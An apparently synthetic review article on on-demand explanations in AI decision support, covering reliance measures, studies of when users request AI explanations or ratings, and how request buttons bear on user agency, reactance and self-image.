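# On-demand explanations in AI decision support: user agency, verification and anchoring bias

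## Decision support, explanations and what "on demand" means

AI decision support is software that gives a person a judgement about a case but leaves the decision to them. Doctors use it to estimate a patient's risk, lenders to assess loan applications, and moderators to filter posts. Many of these systems show their output on every case. On-demand systems hide the output, or the reasons for it, until the user clicks a button. Designers have chosen this approach because it intrudes less, leaves users time to think, and avoids giving advice they did not ask for, which people sometimes resist.

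A doctor may need to judge whether a patient is at high risk of a heart attack or stroke in the coming years. A program takes the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test result, and returns "high risk". The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, includes a program much like this one among its examples. The doctor still has to decide what to do, and may think the program is wrong.

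### The inference and its explanation

An AI inference is the system's prediction, classification or recommendation for a case, such as "high risk". An explanation is the information offered as reasons or evidence for that inference. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts flu. The inference is "flu", and the explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

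Explanations commonly take one of these forms:

- Feature weights give each item of input a score for how far it pushed the inference one way or the other.
- Similar cases show earlier patients who resemble this one, with the model's inference for each and often the true outcome.
- Counterfactuals state what change to the case would have changed the inference, for example a lower blood pressure.
- Written reasons set out the grounds in ordinary prose, which nowadays often comes from a large language model.

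Most of the experiments have used feature weights, according to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, produces such weights without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The explanation therefore approximates the model, and where the model behaves in a complicated way even for near-identical cases, there may be no simple sum that fits it. An explanation can be misleading even when the model's inference is correct, and persuasive even when the inference is wrong.

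An AI's answer and its explanation can also affect the reader differently. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to revise their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. This was a small study of one kind of puzzle. In a separate experiment on verbal logic problems, people who saw written reasons with the AI's answer reached 72.5% accuracy, against 48.5% for people who saw the answer alone.

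### Four arrangements of the same case

A decision-support program can show its output to a doctor in at least four ways. The patient, the model and the inference stay the same, and only the order and conditions of display change.

| Arrangement | How it runs | What the doctor has seen when judging |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic display | The AI's output appears with the patient's record on every case | The record and "high risk", often with an explanation |
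| Decide-first | The doctor records a judgement, then sees the AI's output and may revise | The record alone at the first judgement; the AI's output as well at the second |
| On-demand inference | "High risk" stays hidden until the doctor asks for it | The record, plus the inference only if the doctor asked |
| On-demand explanation | "High risk" is visible; the reasons appear only if the doctor asks | The record and the inference in every case, plus the reasons only if the doctor asked |

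The last two rows are easy to confuse because both designs put a button on the screen. Under on-demand inference, a doctor who doesn't press it judges the patient unaided, whereas under on-demand explanation the doctor has already read "high risk" before deciding whether to press it.

With on-demand inference, a doctor can press the button before forming any view, which puts them in much the same position as under automatic display. Researchers cannot tell from the click whether the doctor had already made a judgement, whereas decide-first records one.

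Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of the four arrangements on a single task. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, some had to choose first, and some could click a button marked "See AI's suggestion", which showed the suggestion and its explanation together. The experiment therefore tests on-demand inference, but it doesn't show what happens when the suggestion is already visible and only the explanation is optional.

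Most of the interactions studied in the research display AI output automatically. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles published up to mid-2023, found 131 distinct sequences of interaction. In 67 of them the AI's answer appeared together with the problem, and in 28 the user judged first. Only 25 involved a request by the user, with 14 including a request for the AI's answer and 13 a request for supporting information (some included both). Some of these requests were compulsory. Users could finish the task without requesting the answer in only three of the 14 sequences, and requesting supporting information was optional in eight of the 13.

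### Measuring reliance

Whether any of these arrangements helps depends on what counts as relying on an AI well. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turn both into fractions:

- Overreliance = wrong inferences the user followed ÷ all wrong inferences
- Underreliance = right inferences the user rejected ÷ all right inferences

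Appropriate reliance covers the remaining outcomes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines it as accepting a correct prediction or correcting an incorrect one. Its rate is the share of all cases in which the user did either.

Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, each judge the same 100 patients as high or low risk. The AI is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20.

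| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right inferences followed, of 80 | 78 | 66 |
| Wrong inferences followed, of 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Overreliance | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
| Underreliance | 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% | 14 ÷ 80 = 17.5% |
| Appropriate reliance | (78 + 6) ÷ 100 = 84% | (66 + 18) ÷ 100 = 84% |

Because there are only two possible answers, a doctor who rejects a wrong one gives the right one, so appropriate reliance here equals accuracy. Ana and Ben are each right on 84 patients, four more than the AI alone, and wrong on 16. But 14 of Ana's mistakes come from accepting a wrong answer from the AI, while 14 of Ben's come from overruling a correct one. If the AI's 20 errors were all high-risk patients marked as low risk, Ana would miss 14 of those patients and Ben would miss two.

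Overreliance is measured as a share of the cases the AI gets wrong, and underreliance as a share of those it gets right, so the same number of mistakes can produce very different rates. Ana and Ben each make 14 mistakes, but Ana's overreliance is 70% and Ben's underreliance is 17.5%, because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong. Experimenters often choose cases on which the AI is wrong more often than it would be in use, partly to have enough errors to count. Le and colleagues made their AI wrong on half of 12 house-price questions. Participants who saw its recommendation and the evidence for it followed the recommendation on about 74% of the questions it got wrong and departed from it on about 18% of those it got right.

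How often a person follows the AI is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they distinguish its correct inferences from its errors. In our example, a doctor who follows the AI on 80 patients could be right on all 100, by rejecting only the 20 errors, or on only 60, by rejecting 20 correct inferences and accepting every error. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) contains the same calculation for an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. A user who follows that AI on two-thirds of cases can have an accuracy anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. A doctor who follows the AI in our example on every patient scores 80% on appropriate reliance without distinguishing any correct inferences from errors.

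There is a further difficulty. Ana may have followed a wrong inference because the AI swayed her, or because she would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes cases in which the person's first judgement already matches the AI's, on the ground that agreement there is no evidence of reliance. Two narrower measures follow from this:

- Relative self-reliance takes the cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the user held firm.
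- Relative AI reliance takes the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the user switched.

Suppose Ana had recorded a first judgement on every patient. On the AI's 20 errors, she was right at first on 10 and had made the same mistake as the AI on the other 10. She kept all 10 of those mistakes, which the AI's agreement could only reinforce, an effect called false confirmation. She also gave up four correct judgements, which brings her to her total of 14 mistakes. Her relative self-reliance is therefore 6 out of 10, or 60%, a milder result than her overreliance of 70%. On the AI's 80 correct inferences, suppose she was wrong at first on 20 and switched to the AI's answer on 18 of them. Her relative AI reliance is then 90%.

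The narrower measures require a first judgement, so they suit experiments in which participants decide before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design. However, these measures do not count false confirmation at all, even though the outcome for the patient is just as bad.

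On-demand inference makes reliance harder to measure. A doctor who never asks for the AI's inference has neither followed nor rejected it, yet the doctor's final judgement will still match it or differ from it. Two of the groups Le and colleagues studied never saw the AI's recommendation, so for them the study measured agreement with the AI rather than reliance on it. A high "overreliance" score in such a group may mean only that people and the AI found the same cases hard.

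### Confirmation bias and anchoring bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh information in ways that favour what one already believes. Someone who has settled on a used car, for instance, spends longer on the good reviews and blames the bad ones on careless owners.

Anchoring bias is the tendency to stay too close to a value or answer seen early, even after better information is available. A buyer who first sees a sofa priced at £2,000 may think £1,400 is a bargain, even though similar sofas sell elsewhere for £1,000.

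### Why designers expected explanations to help

The early case for explanations was based on users' knowledge that models lack. Ribeiro and his co-authors argued that people usually know something about the field and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. One of their examples was a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The explanation for one message showed that the program had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, despite its apparently trustworthy 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

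By the same reasoning, a doctor who sees only "high risk" has little to check it against except a personal estimate. If the explanation lists the patient's record number as the main reason, the doctor can see that something has gone wrong and disregard the rating. If it lists blood pressure and years of smoking, the doctor has some reason to accept the rating. Explanations would thus lower overreliance without raising underreliance. US law contains a similar idea. Clinical software of this kind can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, without relying primarily on the recommendation. The FDA does not extend this exemption to software for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for that review.

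Experiments have often failed to find the expected drop in overreliance. That expectation assumed that users would read each explanation closely, as Buçinca and colleagues observe, and would know enough about the subject to recognise a bad reason.

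## When people ask the AI, and what they leave unasked

An on-demand explanation can help only the people who ask for it. Doctors who see "high risk" beside a patient's name will ask only if they want something from an explanation and think getting it is worth the interruption. They may be surprised, doubtful or curious, hope to learn something, or have to justify the decision to somebody else. But asking takes a few seconds, reading takes effort, and other patients may be waiting.

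### What makes people ask

Decades ago, researchers were already studying when users of knowledge-based systems ask for explanations. These programs reasoned from rules and facts supplied by human experts, and could often show the rules behind a conclusion when a user asked why. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, proposed that whether people ask depends on their expertise, the type of explanation available, and how much they agree with the system. Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that explanations matter to users who notice an anomaly, want to learn, or lack a specific piece of knowledge they need to help solve the problem. For example, a doctor might ask why a fit 35-year-old was rated "high risk" because the rating is surprising, because the doctor wants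 to get better at judging such patients, or because the treatment depends on which risk factor is responsible.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) breaks these needs down further into a checklist of reasons for wanting an explanation. Users can tick that they want to know what the AI just did, whether they have understood it correctly, what it will do next, why it did not decide otherwise, or what it would have done if something had been different. They can also tick that they were surprised and want to know what they missed. Two of the reasons involve a comparison with something that did not happen. A doctor who asks "why high risk?" may mean "why not moderate, as I expected?", and a list of everything that went into the rating might not answer that.

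Professionals also have to account for what they do. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, about a prototype that rates the risk that treatment will fail to control the virus. Participants felt unable to justify acting on a rating if they didn't know how the system had reached it. Some wanted to know the reasons so they could address them. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from lack of transportation, that would be the problem to fix first.

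Another clinician described a narrower rule. They might click for an explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and they felt the risk was moderate or low, but they doubted they would bother if the two ratings matched. This rule saves time, but any mistake the clinician and the AI share would go unexamined. It was also one person's prediction of their own behaviour. The prototype was a static mock-up with three illustrative patients and fixed risk levels, so nobody in the study was deciding whether to click during a real appointment.

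Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, counted how often people clicked to see an AI's explanation. Participants read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident, chose what they would do, saw what the AI had decided, and could then open an explanation of its decision. In the second of two studies, which had 492 participants, some scenarios put only property at risk. In those scenarios, 91.3% of participants opened the explanation when the AI had decided differently from them, and 78.8% when it had decided the same way. When lives were at stake, the figures were 87.4% and 84.9%, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Disagreement prompted more people to open the explanation, but most opened it even when they agreed with the AI.

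Disagreement with the AI can also put people off opening its explanation. Hüholt asked participants to rate, on seven-point scales, how much they had wanted an accurate understanding of the situation and how much they had wanted to protect their original judgement. Each additional point for wanting accuracy was associated with roughly three times the odds of opening the explanation. Among people whose choice differed from the AI's, each additional point for wanting to protect their judgement was associated with a drop of a little over half in those odds. These are correlations between self-reports and clicks, so they do not establish that either motive caused the clicking. They fit the idea that a contrary answer from the AI both raises a question and threatens a view the person already holds.

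### What asking costs

Gregor and Benbasat found that people do not use explanations if getting them takes "too much" effort. They advised tying explanations to the case at hand and providing them automatically where this would not get in the way, or through hypertext links where it would.

Participants in Hüholt's studies had little reason to skip the explanation. It was free, and skipping it saved no time because everyone had to wait a minute and a half regardless. In both studies and both kinds of scenario, between 85% and 88% of participants opened it. Novelty may also have made them curious, since each participant faced a single, unfamiliar decision.

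Requests are much rarer when people work quickly through a series of similar cases. In an experiment by Lu, Wang and Yin, crowd workers judged 20 film reviews each and could ask for a second opinion on any of them. More than 60% never asked. Workers in this series of experiments spent about five to eight seconds on a review. The two sets of studies differ in the task, the pay, the information on offer, and the time and effort needed to ask, so the gap can't be attributed to time and effort alone. But a doctor with a full clinic is in a situation more like the crowd workers' than like that of someone with 90 seconds to fill.

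People who open an explanation also may not read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read explanations in detail, contrary to the initial assumption that they would look at all of them with equal care. The share of people who open an explanation is therefore an upper limit on the share who use it.

### How well requests find the AI's errors

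The case for on-demand explanations would be strong if people asked for them mostly when the AI was wrong, because they would then spend their effort where it was needed. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested something close to this.

Participants decided whether film reviews of 280 to 300 words were positive or negative. They always saw the AI's answer, which was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In two earlier experiments, the researchers had always shown a second opinion next to the AI's answer. Overreliance generally fell, but underreliance rose, partly because the second opinion often contradicted the AI when the AI was right. In the third experiment, with 336 people, the researchers put the second opinion behind a "Request" button, hoping that people would use it more selectively.

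The second opinion was another crowd worker's verdict on the same review, "positive" or "negative", without reasons. Asking for it differs from asking for an explanation or for the AI's inference, which is already on the screen. But as with on-demand explanations, users have read the AI's answer before they decide whether to ask for more.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group had no button. The second had a button that showed the opinion of a worker from a set who had agreed with the AI on about 77% of the reviews. The third had the same button, but the worker came from a set who had agreed with the AI on only 30%.

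| | Peers who mostly agreed with the AI | Peers who mostly disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who ever asked | 34.0% (31 people) | 38.8% (44 people) |
| How often those people asked when the AI was right | 46.54% | 37.48% |
| How often they asked when the AI was wrong | 50.63% | 43.11% |
| Share of their requests that fell on AI errors | about 27% | about 28% |

The last row follows from the two above it. With peers who mostly agreed with the AI, the average requester asked on 46.54% of the 15 reviews that the AI got right and on 50.63% of the five it got wrong:

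- Requests on correct answers: 15 × 0.4654 = 6.98
- Requests on errors: 5 × 0.5063 = 2.53
- Share of requests on errors: 2.53 ÷ (6.98 + 2.53) = 26.6%

A quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, so random button presses would have landed on an error 25% of the time. Participants who used the button did barely better, and they did not ask significantly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.086). Most participants never asked, so the group with the button used it for only about 17% of the AI's wrong answers.

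The effects on reliance depend on which participants are included. Overall, participants with a button followed the AI less often than those without one. Their underreliance was significantly higher, whichever set of peers they could consult. Neither the decrease in overreliance nor the change in accuracy was statistically significant.

Lu and colleagues then looked only at the people who had asked at least once. This analysis was exploratory, so it can suggest an effect but is weak evidence for one. They paired each requester with a participant of similar background from the group without a button, using a score based on age, gender, education, programming knowledge and a short test of reflective thinking, among other things.

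- With peers who mostly agreed with the AI (31 pairs), overreliance was 47% among requesters and 61% among their matches. Underreliance did not rise significantly. Accuracy was 73% against 69%, a difference that could be chance.
- With peers who mostly disagreed with the AI (44 pairs), overreliance was again lower among requesters, but underreliance was higher, and accuracy did not change significantly.

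The researchers suggest two reasons why requests might have helped in the first group. People may ask somewhat more often when the AI is wrong, and peers who usually agree with the AI will seldom talk them out of a correct answer. Judging by the asking rates, the first reason can explain little. The peers' answers distinguished the AI's errors from its correct answers far better. Peers who mostly agreed with the AI contradicted it on about 18% of the reviews it got right and 40% of those it got wrong. If requesters saw opinions in those proportions, about 45% of the contradictions they saw concerned real errors, compared with 27% of their requests. Peers who mostly disagreed with the AI contradicted it at nearly the same rate whether it was right (69%) or wrong (73%), so their contradictions carried almost no information. If there was a benefit, much of it would then have come from the opinions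 people saw rather than from when they chose to ask.

The participants were crowd workers doing a quick task, and experts might be better at sensing when something is wrong. The experiment also could not show how well people target their requests when they ask for the AI's reasoning.

### Wanting the answer but not the reasons

The people described so far didn't ask because asking seemed unnecessary or too much trouble, but some people don't ask because they would rather not know. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers for a private US lender that issued real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one of two borrowers low risk and the other high risk. Participants could approve both loans or follow the AI and approve only one.

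The experiment is unusual in separating requests for the AI's risk rating from requests for its explanation. Under the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), most participants would choose only whether to see the explanation, while about a quarter would first choose whether to see the risk rating. The planned sample was 2,500 people. Half would receive a bonus that did not depend on loan outcomes, and half a bonus that depended on repayment. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00.

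About 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings and about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Tying participants' pay to loan repayment made them more likely to seek the rating and, according to Altiorem, 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

They seem to have avoided the explanation because of what it might reveal. The AI counted being female or non-White against a borrower. Anyone who read that and still followed the rating would knowingly be going along with discrimination for a better chance of a bonus, but without reading it they could think of the decision as purely financial. When participants saw that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating, they became 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally.

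In one version of the experiment, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, and the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. It also shrank when participants expected the explanation to cover only financial factors. This suggests that people paid for repayment don't avoid explanations simply because the rating already tells them which borrower is the better bet. If that were the reason, they would avoid explanations of every kind.

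Choosing not to look did not protect people from blame. Other participants could reduce a loan officer's bonus at a small cost to themselves, and Altiorem reports that penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the rating.

When a lender or hospital installs an explanation button so that staff can catch unfair ratings, the people with the strongest financial reason to accept the AI's rating may be the least inclined to press the button, even though they are keen to see the rating itself. A high rate of requests for ratings would not reveal this problem.

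### Misjudging what an explanation is worth

People can also pass up an explanation they have no reason to avoid. A second experiment by Chan removed the question of fairness and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. The plan in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) called for 1,000 participants, who each had to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. The AI had rated the applicant high-risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind that rating.

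The bidding used a standard method for getting people to state what something is worth to them. Participants name the most they would pay, and a price is then drawn at random. If the price is at or below their bid, they buy at that price; otherwise they buy nothing. Participants do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because a lower bid could miss a bargain and a higher one could make them overpay.

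The applicant had a two-year gap in employment. After a first round of bidding, participants read a private note, unavailable to the AI, saying that the gap came from a training programme, not from losing a job. The AI had learned from data in which a gap usually meant a lost job. Participants could use the note to correct the AI's rating only if the gap had driven that rating, which they could learn from the explanation.

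An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the gap drove the rating. Before reading the note, participants expect a 30% chance of repayment whichever feature was responsible. They should predict default, which will be right 70% of the time, and the explanation gives them no reason to change that prediction. After reading the note, they expect an 80% chance of repayment if the gap was responsible, and still 30% if something else was. Without the explanation, their best prediction is repayment, which will be right 55% of the time. With it, they can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and be right 75% of the time. The explanation therefore improves accuracy by 20 percentage points after the note, compared with none before it.

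In the experiment, bids instead fell by 25.6% after participants read the note. Participants may have felt they had already learned what they needed, and so treated the note as a replacement for the explanation rather than something to combine with it. In a separate group, Chan walked participants through the two possibilities first, and their bids rose by 23.7%. Every participant bid first without the note and then with it, so boredom or fading curiosity might have lowered the second bid. But that alone can't explain the drop, because the walkthrough group bid in the same order and its bids rose.

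Doctors are often in the same position. A doctor might know that a patient ran up three flights of stairs just before a blood pressure reading. If the program returns "high risk", the doctor needs to know how much the rating depends on blood pressure, so the explanation is more useful than it would be for a patient the doctor knew nothing special about. But if people behave as they did in Chan's experiment, a doctor with extra knowledge may feel less need to ask. With any on-demand explanation, users have to guess whether it is worth having before they see it.

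### Who asks

Personality might help predict who uses a request button; curious people, for example, might use it more. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used data on job applicants to compare four types of on-demand explanation. Some described how the model worked, either for the individual case or in general, some gave statistics about the training data, and some combined the two. The study also measured three traits: need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking; epistemic curiosity, the desire for new knowledge; and a broader tendency to seek new experiences and accept uncertainty.

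Neither the type of explanation nor any of the traits significantly affected accuracy or overreliance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Cau and Spano found that people who scored higher on the broad measure of curiosity asked for help less often. Those people were also more confident in their decisions, as were people with a high need for cognition.

This finding makes more sense if curiosity about the world differs from curiosity about a particular AI answer. *Metrics for Explainable AI* argues that the usual curiosity questionnaires are of little use here because they treat curiosity as a lasting trait, whereas curiosity about an AI system depends on the task and the moment. A curious person may also prefer to work a problem out alone. The finding comes from an after-the-fact analysis of a single experiment, though.

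Cau and Spano also found that people who requested help were less confident. They suggest that seeking support may undermine people's self-confidence. It is equally plausible that less confident people are more likely to ask for help, or that hard cases make everyone both less confident and more likely to ask.

### Why askers and non-askers are hard to compare

The same problem affects every study in which users decide whether to ask. Researchers can compare how well people did with and without the information, but the people who asked, and the cases they asked about, already differed from the rest.

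Suppose a doctor sees 60 easy patients and 40 hard ones, and is right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The doctor opens the explanation for every hard patient and for none of the easy ones, and the explanations have no effect. Recorded accuracy will be 60% with an explanation and 90% without, so an analyst who compared the two would wrongly conclude that explanations lower accuracy by 30 percentage points. Useless explanations can also look helpful, if conscientious doctors open more of them and would have made fewer mistakes anyway.

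In the film-review experiment, participants who asked at least once had less education and less programming knowledge than those who never asked, so Lu and colleagues matched people on background. But matching can remove only the differences that researchers have measured, and a questionnaire at the end of a task doesn't capture who was paying attention or who had begun to distrust the AI. Someone in the group without a button whose background matches a requester's might never have asked, even if given one.

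Participants who could consult peers who mostly agreed with the AI showed more underreliance overall than the group without a button, but requesters did not show significantly more than their matches. If asking did not raise underreliance, the increase should have come from the two-thirds of the group who never saw a second opinion. An unused button might conceivably make people more suspicious of the AI, but it seems at least as likely that the matching was imperfect or that 31 pairs were too few to give a reliable answer.

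Random assignment avoids the problem by comparing everyone who had the button, including those who never used it, with everyone who did not. This measures the effect of offering the information, which a hospital needs to know when choosing between two versions of its software, but it is less informative about the effect of reading it. If only a third of people ask, a drop of 15 percentage points in their overreliance is only about five points across the whole group, which is easy to miss in a small study.

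To measure how an explanation affects people who want one, researchers could let everyone ask and then grant a random half of the requests. Both groups would have asked about the same kinds of case and for the same kinds of reason, so a difference in their later decisions would come from granting or refusing the request.

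## What control over the request does for user agency

A request button might be worth having even if it did nothing for accuracy, because it leaves the user in charge. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, list "On-demand initiation preserves agency" among five design patterns for AI writing tools. Whether it does depends on what agency means, and people use the word for at least three things:

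- Control over timing means that the user decides when the AI's help arrives, and whether it arrives at all.
- Authorship of the judgement means that the final answer comes from the user's own assessment of the case. Philosophers discuss a similar idea as "sourcehood", which Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, describe as the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their actions.
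- The feeling of control is the user's sense of being in charge. The survey in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) asks about this, defining the sense of agency as a feeling of controlling one's actions and their outcomes.

User agency is the actual power to steer and own a decision, and it includes control over timing and authorship. Users' feeling of control may not match that power.

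Suppose Ana, a doctor, uses a program that predicts a patient's risk on demand. She opens a patient's file and requests a prediction before reading the file. The program returns "high risk". She skims the file, notices the years of smoking, and writes "high risk". She feels in charge because she chose to ask and was free to write something else. But if the program had returned "low risk" for the same patient, she would have noticed the normal blood pressure instead and written "low risk". Ana controlled when she saw the prediction, but the prediction determined her judgement.

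*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that when an AI assistant acts for a user, keeping the final choice over whether to use the AI's work is not enough to establish the user's control.

A doctor can use the AI's rating and still be the author of the judgement. Ben's program automatically shows a rating for every patient. When it rates one patient "high risk", Ben examines the patient and decides the rating is too high because the program treats someone who gave up smoking 20 years ago like a current smoker. The judgement is his, even though he had no control over when the rating appeared. A third doctor might accept every rating for a certain kind of patient after checking that the program usually judges those patients better than the doctor does. That doctor is the author of a sensible policy, but not of each judgement made under it.

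The feeling of control is the easiest of these to measure, but it can mislead. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, point out that questionnaires capture only perceived agency. They give the example of close-door buttons in lifts, which create "illusory agency" by satisfying people without doing anything. A request button does have an effect, but high ratings for "I felt in control" would not show how large it is. Researchers could measure authorship more directly by changing the AI's answer on the same case and checking how far users' final answers move with it.

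### The case for letting users ask

The most direct argument for on-demand inference is that it lets users form their own view before seeing the AI's. A doctor can read the record, examine the patient and reach a judgement while the AI's answer is still hidden. If she then asks for the answer, she can compare it with her own, although she can also ask for it before she has formed a view. Nair, Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?*, found that people who received AI help only on request were less likely to be misled by it than people who received it unasked, although choosing to consult an AI has not always protected people's judgement.

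On-demand explanations offer much less of this protection, because the doctor has already seen the rating. She can still think through the reasons herself before opening the program's explanation.

People may also resist advice they did not ask for, or feel that someone doubts their competence.

### Resistance to unsolicited advice

Psychologists call this resistance reactance, a drive to win back a freedom that seems threatened. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. In one of his examples, Mr Smith likes to play golf on Sundays, but when Mrs Smith tells him he has to, pottering in his workshop becomes more attractive. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested the theory's account of the process on advice in an experiment with 955 people, and it fitted the data better than the alternatives.

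Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, showed how strong the effect can be. In their second experiment, 90 students read about four granola bars, one of which was clearly better than another on both taste and calories. A health and fitness magazine then either strongly recommended the better bar or strongly advised against it. To vary whether the choice was real, the experiment led some students to believe they might receive the bar they chose and others to believe they might receive one picked at random.

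| Share choosing the attractive bar | Magazine recommended it | Magazine recommended against it |
|---|---|---|
| Might receive the bar they chose | 65.2% | 95.0% |
| Might receive a random bar | 75.0% | 44.4% |

Students tended to follow the magazine when the choice had no consequences, but when the choice was real, nearly all of them chose the bar the magazine had warned against, and they were very confident (9.5 out of 10). A later experiment with cars found the same pattern among people who scored high on a questionnaire about resenting restrictions. Of these, 92.0% chose the car when *Car and Driver* magazine advised against it, compared with 47.1% when the magazine recommended it. Among people with low scores, about half chose the car either way.

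Reactance feels like independence, but it also makes people's choices less their own. A student who picks a bar because the magazine opposed it is as influenced by the magazine as one who follows its advice. A doctor reacting this way might reject a correct "high risk" rating, which would count as underreliance.

These experiments do not show that a request button would help, because none of them included advice that people had asked for. The advice came from a magazine or, in one experiment, sometimes from a shopper at a taste test, whose opinion had no significant effect. The advice always arrived after students had seen the options and could form a preference. Fitzsimons and Lehmann say it is unclear whether the results would hold if advice arrived earlier, or at the same time as the options, as it does under automatic display. A doctor who forms a view and then asks for the AI's inference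 is in some ways closer to the students, since the inference may contradict what she already believes. She might accept the contradiction more easily because she asked for the inference, but the experiments did not test this.

### Help as a threat to self-image

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, compared requested help with unrequested help. They asked full-time workers in the United States to read a short scenario in which they were preparing a presentation for a client, and to say how they would react. In some versions they asked for help with ideas, and in others a message offering help popped up while they were working.

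The first study had 761 participants, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. The second had 571 participants, and the helper was always an imaginary PowerPoint add-on. This study distinguished two kinds of unrequested help. In one, the add-on offered to work on ideas and asked, "Would you like me to proceed?" In the other, it had already produced a draft presentation.

Participants then rated statements that measured the threat to their self-image, such as that the helper "makes me question my competence". They also rated their willingness to accept the help. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

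| Scenario | Threat to self-image | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Add-on, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Add-on, offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Add-on, automatic | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Participants found unrequested help more threatening than requested help in both studies, but the effect was small for AI. With ChatGPT, the gap was a third of a point, and whether participants had asked for help explained about 0.8% of the variation in threat (partial eta squared = 0.008). With a colleague, the gap was a full point, and asking explained 6.9% of the variation. In the second study, the three kinds of help together explained 2.2%. Every average was below the middle of the scale, so participants tended to disagree that the help threatened them.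 Even when they had asked for help, they found it more threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor.

The add-on's question, "Would you like me to proceed?", did not reliably lower the threat. The average threat was slightly higher with the question than without it, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.518). Based on the reported averages and spread, the question is unlikely to have lowered the threat by more than about 0.2 points. This matters for designers who treat a confirmation step as equivalent to a user's request. A pop-up that reads "Risk rating available. View it?" lets the doctor refuse the rating, but unlike an unobtrusive button in the corner, it interrupts her and may imply that she needs the rating.

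The scenarios differed in more than who took the first step, however. Participants who imagined typing "can you help me with this?" also imagined wanting help. The others read only that a message appeared while they were working, and they may have pictured themselves managing well without help. Part of the gap could therefore reflect whether people wanted help. Participants also never received any help or used a real system. The scenarios involved a client presentation, and people expect others to judge them on that kind of work. A risk rating that appears on every patient's record may seem less personal, because it isn't a response to anything the doctor has done.

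Similarly, in a small study, *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people reported significantly less agency and control when they composed email replies by answering the AI's questions than when they wrote their own prompts or worked without AI.

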